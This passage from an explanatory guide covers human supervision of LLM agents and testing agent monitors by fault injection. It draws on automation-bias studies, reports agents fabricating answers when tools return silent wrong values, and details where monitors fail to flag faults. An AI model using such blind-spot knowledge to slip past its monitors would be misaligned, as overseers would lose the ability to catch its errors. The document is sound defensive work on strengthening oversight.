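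This lack of checking is called complacency. The researchers suggest that people who see software perform consistently form an early, fixed opinion of how good it is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people. The gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when participants had other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to other tasks.

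Even the better software in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, so participants got frequent reminders that it could fail. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the software failed only once in a session, which is closer to normal use. Many participants who had other tasks missed that failure, more often when it came late in the session than when it came early.

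### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, Skitka describes two errors that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka had 80 students complete simulated flights in which they tracked a target, reported when they passed points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

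On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student followed none. The students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain these errors.

Trained pilots make the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire.

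A pilot might do this deliberately, since ignoring a real fire is worse than losing one engine. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, also tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This suggests at least some pilots believed they had confirmed a problem when they hadn't.

### How reliable an aid has to be

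Skitka's aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it raised the share of correct responses from 82% to 94%. On the 12 where it failed, it lowered the share from 99% to 47%. If students treated a worse aid the same way, gains and losses would balance when the aid failed on a share $p$ of events, where

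$$0.127\,(1-p) = 0.516\,p.$$

This gives $p \approx 0.20$, so an aid that was right less than 80% of the time would do more harm than good. The students without an aid did unusually well on those 12 events. If they had scored only their usual 82%, the break-even point would be about 73%.

Wickens and Dixon found a similar figure in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), which pooled 20 studies. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. But according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

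These thresholds are a poor guide for monitors of rare faults. Skitka's students had an event every 40 seconds, but an agent may read thousands of uncorrupted results between corrupted ones. If 1% of results are corrupted, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% is right only 95% of the time but is far more useful. A developer should therefore look at the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

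Misses and false alarms also affect people differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision warning aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but participants complied with alarms more often when the aid tended to miss dangers and relied on its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms.

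A supervisor who gets many false alarms from a monitor is therefore likely to start dismissing real ones. *Humans and Automation* adds that designers often cause this problem by setting the alarm threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Misses may do less harm when the supervisor notices them, since they should then prompt more checking. Jackson and colleagues made misses as noticeable as false alarms, but a monitor that misses a silent fault gives no sign of it, so the supervisor may keep assuming that no alarm means no fault.

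### How people search for the cause

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how technicians repair electronics, distinguished two ways to locate a suspected fault. In a symptomatic search, the person matches the symptoms to a fault they already know. In a topographic search, they trace the system part by part and check whether each part behaves as it should.

Suppose a travel agent quotes $90 for a flight to Tokyo. A supervisor who has seen the cache return old fares may recognise the pattern and clear the cache. This takes seconds and is often right. But clearing the cache won't help if the fare supplier has started listing prices in a different currency. The supervisor has never seen this fault, so can't recognise it from memory. Worse, a new fault can resemble a familiar one. The Three Mile Island operators, for example, interpreted a high water level the way they always had.

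A topographic search can find a fault that nobody has seen before. Suppose the fare passes through eight stages between the airline and the user. The supervisor checks the value after the fourth stage. If it is wrong there, the fault is in the first four stages; otherwise, it is in the last four. Each check halves the number of possible locations, so three checks are enough to find the faulty stage.

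This method requires a map of the system and a way to tell the correct value at each stage. A supervisor can trace a fare through software, but usually not through the LLM's internal computations. People also tend to search inefficiently. In experiments on fault-finding in networks of parts, the American engineer William Rouse found that people made poor use of normal test results, even though these rule out parts too. An agent's handover could help by listing the checks that passed.

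### Whether monitoring erodes skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to the two jobs automation leaves them, which are watching a machine that rarely fails and taking over when it does. People cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. They also get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, so their skills fade, but a takeover often demands more skill than normal work because something has already gone wrong.

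Later evidence supports this more strongly for mental skills than for manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, the skill needed to catch silent faults.

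Casner blames mistakes on pilots who don't understand what the automation is doing and may not be paying attention, according to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014). Automation is supposed to free time for planning, but the pilots Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied did not necessarily spend all of that time thinking about the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *What Were They Thinking*.

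*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports similar evidence from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients might explain part of the drop.

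Short breaks from a task seem harmless. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual control, four times. Their performance showed no lasting drop when they took a task back. The experiment was too short to test Bainbridge's claim about years of disuse, but it suggests that a supervisor can switch regularly between monitoring and doing the work.

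### People checking AI output

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases with diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points on average.

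The doctors' training therefore did not fully protect them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, links automation bias to real harm to users and bystanders, including false legal accusations.

| Who was checking | What was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students without an aid (Skitka) | An event that nothing announced | Missed 3% |
| Students with an aid (Skitka) | The same events | Missed 41% |
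| Students with an aid (Skitka) | An instruction that the gauges contradicted | Followed 65% |
| Pilots (Aviation Today) | A false fire warning | Virtually all shut down an engine |
| Doctors (Qazi and colleagues) | Wrong advice in half the cases | Scored 73.3% instead of 84.9% |
| LLM agents (Kraishan) | A silent wrong value from a tool | Missed 41% |

The tasks and measures differ too much to rank people against agents. The matching 41% figures are a coincidence, and the agents also flagged many correct results as wrong, an error Skitka didn't measure. Still, these results give no reason to think that a person with an automated aid can reliably catch what an agent misses.

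If the agent and its supervisor each missed 41% of faults independently, about 17% would get past both. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the supervisor often reads the agent's summary, which rarely mentions the agent's doubts. None of these experiments involved supervising an agent through a long task, so the supervisor's detection rate could be higher or lower than these figures.

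### Designing the supervisor's job

The best-supported change is to give supervisors time to monitor the agent without other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they did nothing else. A company could schedule two 15-minute reviews a day instead of asking someone to glance at the agent between emails. The length of each review is a matter of judgement, but Bainbridge's figure of half an hour is a reasonable upper limit.

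Experiments also support handing some of the work back to people. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that shifting tasks between people and automation improved monitoring, whether the shifts followed a model or responded to the person's performance. The travel agent's supervisor might book one trip in twenty by hand. This would also preserve the skills needed to take over, although no one has tested that schedule.

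Evidence partly supports planting faults to keep supervisors alert. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags for this purpose. The experiments on reliability suggest that the pattern of faults matters more than their number. Among participants whose automation had constant reliability, those who had to catch seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those who had to catch two, though these groups were small. A developer who plants faults should therefore vary how often they appear. This may not work as well as real changes in reliability, because a supervisor might learn to recognise the planted faults.

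Supervisors may not check the agent's summary even when the raw evidence is shown beside it. Skitka's students had correct gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions. One remedy, as with a second language model, is to withhold the agent's figure until the supervisor has looked up the fare and entered it. This is a judgement based on how the errors arise, and the experiments described here did not test it.

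The case for using only a few checks also rests mostly on judgement. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) used observations of flight crews to show that checklists and monitoring work less well than people generally assume. A pilot who has found every switch in its usual position hundreds of times may stop looking closely. For the travel agent, checking the fare, the dates and the booking against independent sources would cover the most costly errors.

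Other common measures have weak support. A company may require the supervisor to sign off on each purchase to make them accountable, but making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Adding a second supervisor isn't a dependable fix either, because two-person crews make the same omission and commission errors.

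The supervisor also needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. No experiment described here tested this, but noticing a fault helps little if the agent keeps buying tickets while the supervisor waits for approval. Users should have a quick way to reach the supervisor, since user complaints helped expose the faults in Claude. The company can decide in advance how much suspicion justifies a stop. If an hour's pause costs $200 and an hour of purchases at wrong fares would cost $5,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the supervisor thinks the chance of wrong fares is above 4%.

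## Testing the monitor with planted faults

If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, either nothing went wrong or the monitor missed it. To tell which, a developer can plant faults on purpose, a method that engineers call fault injection. The developer then knows what each fault changed and when. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose fault types, sizes and start times from the list of channels.
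2. Plant each fault so that only the reported value changes.
3. Confirm that the fault took effect.
4. Run the same tasks without a fault.
5. Score the runs without knowing which ones contained a fault.

### Planting a fault

Kraishan's test software is a good model. It alters one tool result and nothing else. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to check that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault occurred exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that the same inputs always produced the same fault.

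Tests of a monitor for the delivery vehicle's wheel speed would need to include bias, drift and stuck values, with errors of different sizes, such as 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 km/h. The smallest errors show where detection begins to fail. The faults should also start at different times. In Kraishan's study, the median fault occurred at the third step, when a monitor has few earlier results for comparison, so a test also needs later faults.

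How long a planted fault lasts can decide whether a monitor catches it. Kraishan's faults lasted for one call, so a monitor that repeated every query would catch nearly all of them, but it would miss a service that returns the same wrong value twice. The test software in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* has a rule for how each fault responds to a retry. For example, a timeout clears on half of all retries, but a truncated result stays truncated.

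Some planted faults have no effect. In that study, 118 of 2,100 faults never occurred because the agent didn't make the targeted call. Truncation occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result had only one row. If a developer counted those 84 as misses, a monitor that caught 90% of the real truncations would appear to catch only 65%. The test software should save both the true and reported values so that the developer can exclude such cases and state how many there were.

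### Why one clean run is not enough

Comparing each faulty run with one clean run of the same task can overstate the harm a fault does, because clean runs also differ from each other. In Kraishan's data, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The comparison would suggest that a silent wrong value spoiled 39.6% of runs, but nearly all of that apparent damage was normal variation. Timeouts and renamed parameters would have looked just as harmful.

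Such low agreement doesn't require a very erratic agent. If an agent reaches one end state in 76% of runs and another in 24%, the chance that two runs match is

$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.64.$$

Agreement between clean runs ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% across Kraishan's models, so each model needs its own baseline.

Scores also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs each of six agent configurations on a software repair test. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.

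Replaying recorded tool results removes part of this variation. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records all tool responses in a clean run, then replays them with one changed. Calls that aren't in the recording go to the real tool. The LLM can still choose different words or actions by chance, although a repeat of 36 scenarios gave identical pass and fail results. One clean run is enough for fully repeatable calculations. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with and without planted bit flips from the same random seed, so any difference in the weights came from the flips.

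A developer can run each task in four ways, with or without the fault and with or without the monitor. The clean runs with the monitor show how much harm its false alarms do. The developer needs to check these runs for genuine errors, because a tool may reject a call even without a planted fault. Kraishan's agents acknowledged 90% of such errors in clean runs, and it would have been unfair to count those acknowledgements as false alarms.

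### Hiding the condition

Software can record whether an alarm sounded, but someone may have to judge whether a written warning refers to the planted fault. A scorer who knows which runs were faulty may read vague warnings too generously. Kraishan gave an LLM judge only the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and used it to score clean runs in the same way.

Simple questions with known answers make scoring more consistent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two LLM judges agreed in 67% of runs when they classified the exact type of agent behaviour, and in 94% when they compared the final answer with the correct one.

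The agent and the monitor shouldn't receive clues that a fault has been planted. When a tool's real result was empty, Kraishan's software returned a placeholder string, which a monitor could learn to recognise. This affected only 2 of 374 analysed trials with silent faults.

### A detector that caught every planted fault

A perfect score can reflect the choice of faults more than the quality of the monitor. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested a detector for an agent that extracts values from datasheets, which are manufacturers' specifications for electronic components. They had found that a formatting setting blocked one model's tools. The model gave correct values without opening the datasheet, so checking the values alone would never reveal the problem.

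Ye and Lin's detector checks the record of tool calls, not the value the agent reports. It flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet, or if it navigated but never searched the text or extracted a table. They planted faults by running each of 25 specifications twice, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools, with the answer fixed to a value already known to pass. The detector flagged all 50 of these runs and none of 207 normal runs with correct answers.

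Ye and Lin say that the detector caught the 50 faults "by construction". They had withheld exactly the tools its two rules check for, so the result shows that the rules work as written but not that they catch other faults.

They also tried faults that the two rules don't cover. In 100 runs, the tools worked but returned either empty content or pages from a different component's datasheet. The agents answered in eight of these runs. All eight answers were wrong, and six came from the wrong datasheet. Neither rule can flag such a run, because the agent has called all the expected tools. Checking whether the quoted text appeared in the right datasheet caught those six, but it also flagged five runs in which the agent had declined to answer.

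### What 50 out of 50 can show

Even with well-chosen faults, 50 catches leave room for misses. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of faults, it catches 50 independent ones in a row with probability $(1-m)^{50}$. This probability falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

With this result, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. When a monitor catches all $n$ planted faults, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

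| Faults planted | Faults missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 20% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the 50 faults consist of ten types with five examples each, the first row applies to each type, so a monitor could catch all 50 planted faults and still miss almost half of the other faults of one type. These limits don't cover fault types that the developer didn't plant.

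The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ye and Lin's 207 clean runs came from repeated tests of the same 25 specifications on three models. If all 207 were independent, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be 1.4%. Counting each combination of specification and model once raises the limit to 4.0%, and counting only the specifications raises it to about 11%. Running the same specifications more times would do little to lower the 11% limit.

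### Faults the monitor was not built for

To avoid Ye and Lin's problem, a developer can hold back whole types of fault for testing. For example, the team could build the travel agent's monitor using fares that are too high or too low, then test it on out-of-date fares and missing hotels. Holding back only some of the wrong fares would be a weaker test, because the monitor could pass just by recognising wrong fares. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the monitor's rules should choose the held-back types from the channel list. If the team changes the monitor after a test, the next test needs new types of fault.

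Real incidents are another source of faults that nobody designed around the monitor.

| Incident | Planted version |
|---|---|
| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning after a long break | Leave a test session idle for over an hour, then delete old reasoning on every turn |
| A small share of Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Send a few test users to a wrongly configured server, and keep them there |
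| Two of an Airbus A321's three angle sensors froze | Freeze two of three channels at the same value |
| A research database ignored a misspelled filter | Return the unfiltered count |

A test needs to reproduce the conditions in which a fault occurs as well as the fault itself. A test without the idle hour would not reproduce Anthropic's deletion bug. The server fault depended on where the model ran. According to Anthropic, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so a test on that platform alone would almost certainly have missed it.

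### What to report

A single detection rate depends on which faults the tester planted. The results for the travel agent's monitor might look like this (the figures are made up).

| Planted fault | Caught | 95% interval | Median delay | Right channel named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare 5% too high | 21 of 60 | 24–48% | 3 calls | 15 of 21 |
| Fare 20% too high | 54 of 60 | 80–95% | 1 call | 50 of 54 |
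| Fare 50% too high | 60 of 60 | 94–100% | 0 calls | 60 of 60 |
| One hotel missing from a list of ten | 12 of 60 | 12–32% | 6 calls | 7 of 12 |

The overall detection rate is 61%, but none of the rows has a rate close to that. The delays cover only the faults that the monitor caught, so a monitor that missed all the faults that take longest to detect would look fast.

The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* shows the same problem with real data. It combines a second LLM with code that checks whether the values in an answer appear in the tool results. The monitor reduced the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer from 17.3% to 10.8%. With truncated data, the fault that caused the most fabrication, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks but no LLM check of the final answer, the share was 40.7%.

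A report should give false alarms per hour for a monitor that runs continuously, or per thousand calls for one that checks tool results. If a monitor raises none in 4,000 independent clean calls, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per thousand. The effect of a false alarm also matters. In an early version of the same monitor, an LLM judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

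The last item is the expense, delay and extra calls the monitor adds. The finished monitor's step-by-step supervision used an average of 6.4 LLM calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. To decide whether the monitor is worthwhile, a developer has to compare this overhead with the faults it catches.

### Testing in live operation

A test before release is weak evidence of how well a monitor will work after the next software update. The developer can store the planted faults and rerun them after every change to the agent, its tools or the monitor. Mazumder and Lia use such reruns to check repairs. Automatic retries raised their weakest agent's success rate with tool failures from as low as 30% to 100%, but the agent still passed only three or four in ten scenarios with out-of-date data.

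These tests need to use the version customers receive. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff missed the Claude Code faults partly because they used different versions from the public ones.

Some tests should also run in the live service, with precautions so that they don't cause harm:

- **Give the false value only to the monitor.** The travel agent receives the true fare of $900, while the monitor receives $90 and should raise an alarm. This doesn't test whether an alarm stops the agent.
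- **Use a test account for the full path.** A fictional traveller can try to book a room at a test hotel, so that the monitor has to stop a purchase without any real money at stake.
- **Make each fault end by itself.** Altenbernd and colleagues' software restores the original value right after the corrupted calculation. A tool result needs a similar limit, plus a clean-up of any memory or records that stored the false value.
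- **Keep a separate log of planted faults.** If an alarm doesn't match an entry, staff should treat it as real, even during a test.

Testers shouldn't feed false speeds to a delivery vehicle in traffic. They can instead run its monitor on recorded drives with planted errors while the vehicle is parked. Live tests can also help keep supervisors alert.

One test a day would reveal that a monitor has stopped working completely after half a day on average. A partial decline takes much longer to detect. If the monitor starts missing 10% of faults, the first missed test comes after ten days on average, and 30 successful tests in a row are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%.

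### When the monitor fails silently

A monitor can fail silently, just like a sensor. In the simplest case, the program has crashed or someone has switched it off. A regular "still running" signal reveals this, but a program can run without checking anything. It is better for the monitor to report how many results it has checked, which should match the number the agent received.

A monitor can also miss a fault that doesn't trigger it. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* started supervising only after an error had appeared, and a truncated result produces no error. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated results.

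Other checks run every time but cannot raise an alarm for the fault they are meant to catch. Ye and Lin's live service searches the datasheet for each quoted passage. It raises a flag if the search program crashes but not if it finds no match, so an invented quotation passes. The service also uses different rules from the detector that caught all 50 faults, so that result doesn't apply to it. None of the service's rules had raised a flag in the 14 jobs where they could, but this doesn't show whether the quotation check works.

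A planted fault tests the whole chain, from the false value to the person who should receive the alarm. A separate program should plant the fault and warn staff if no alarm arrives within a set time. That program can fail too, so it should send a daily message such as "3 faults planted, 3 alarms received". Someone should be responsible for noticing when the message doesn't come.
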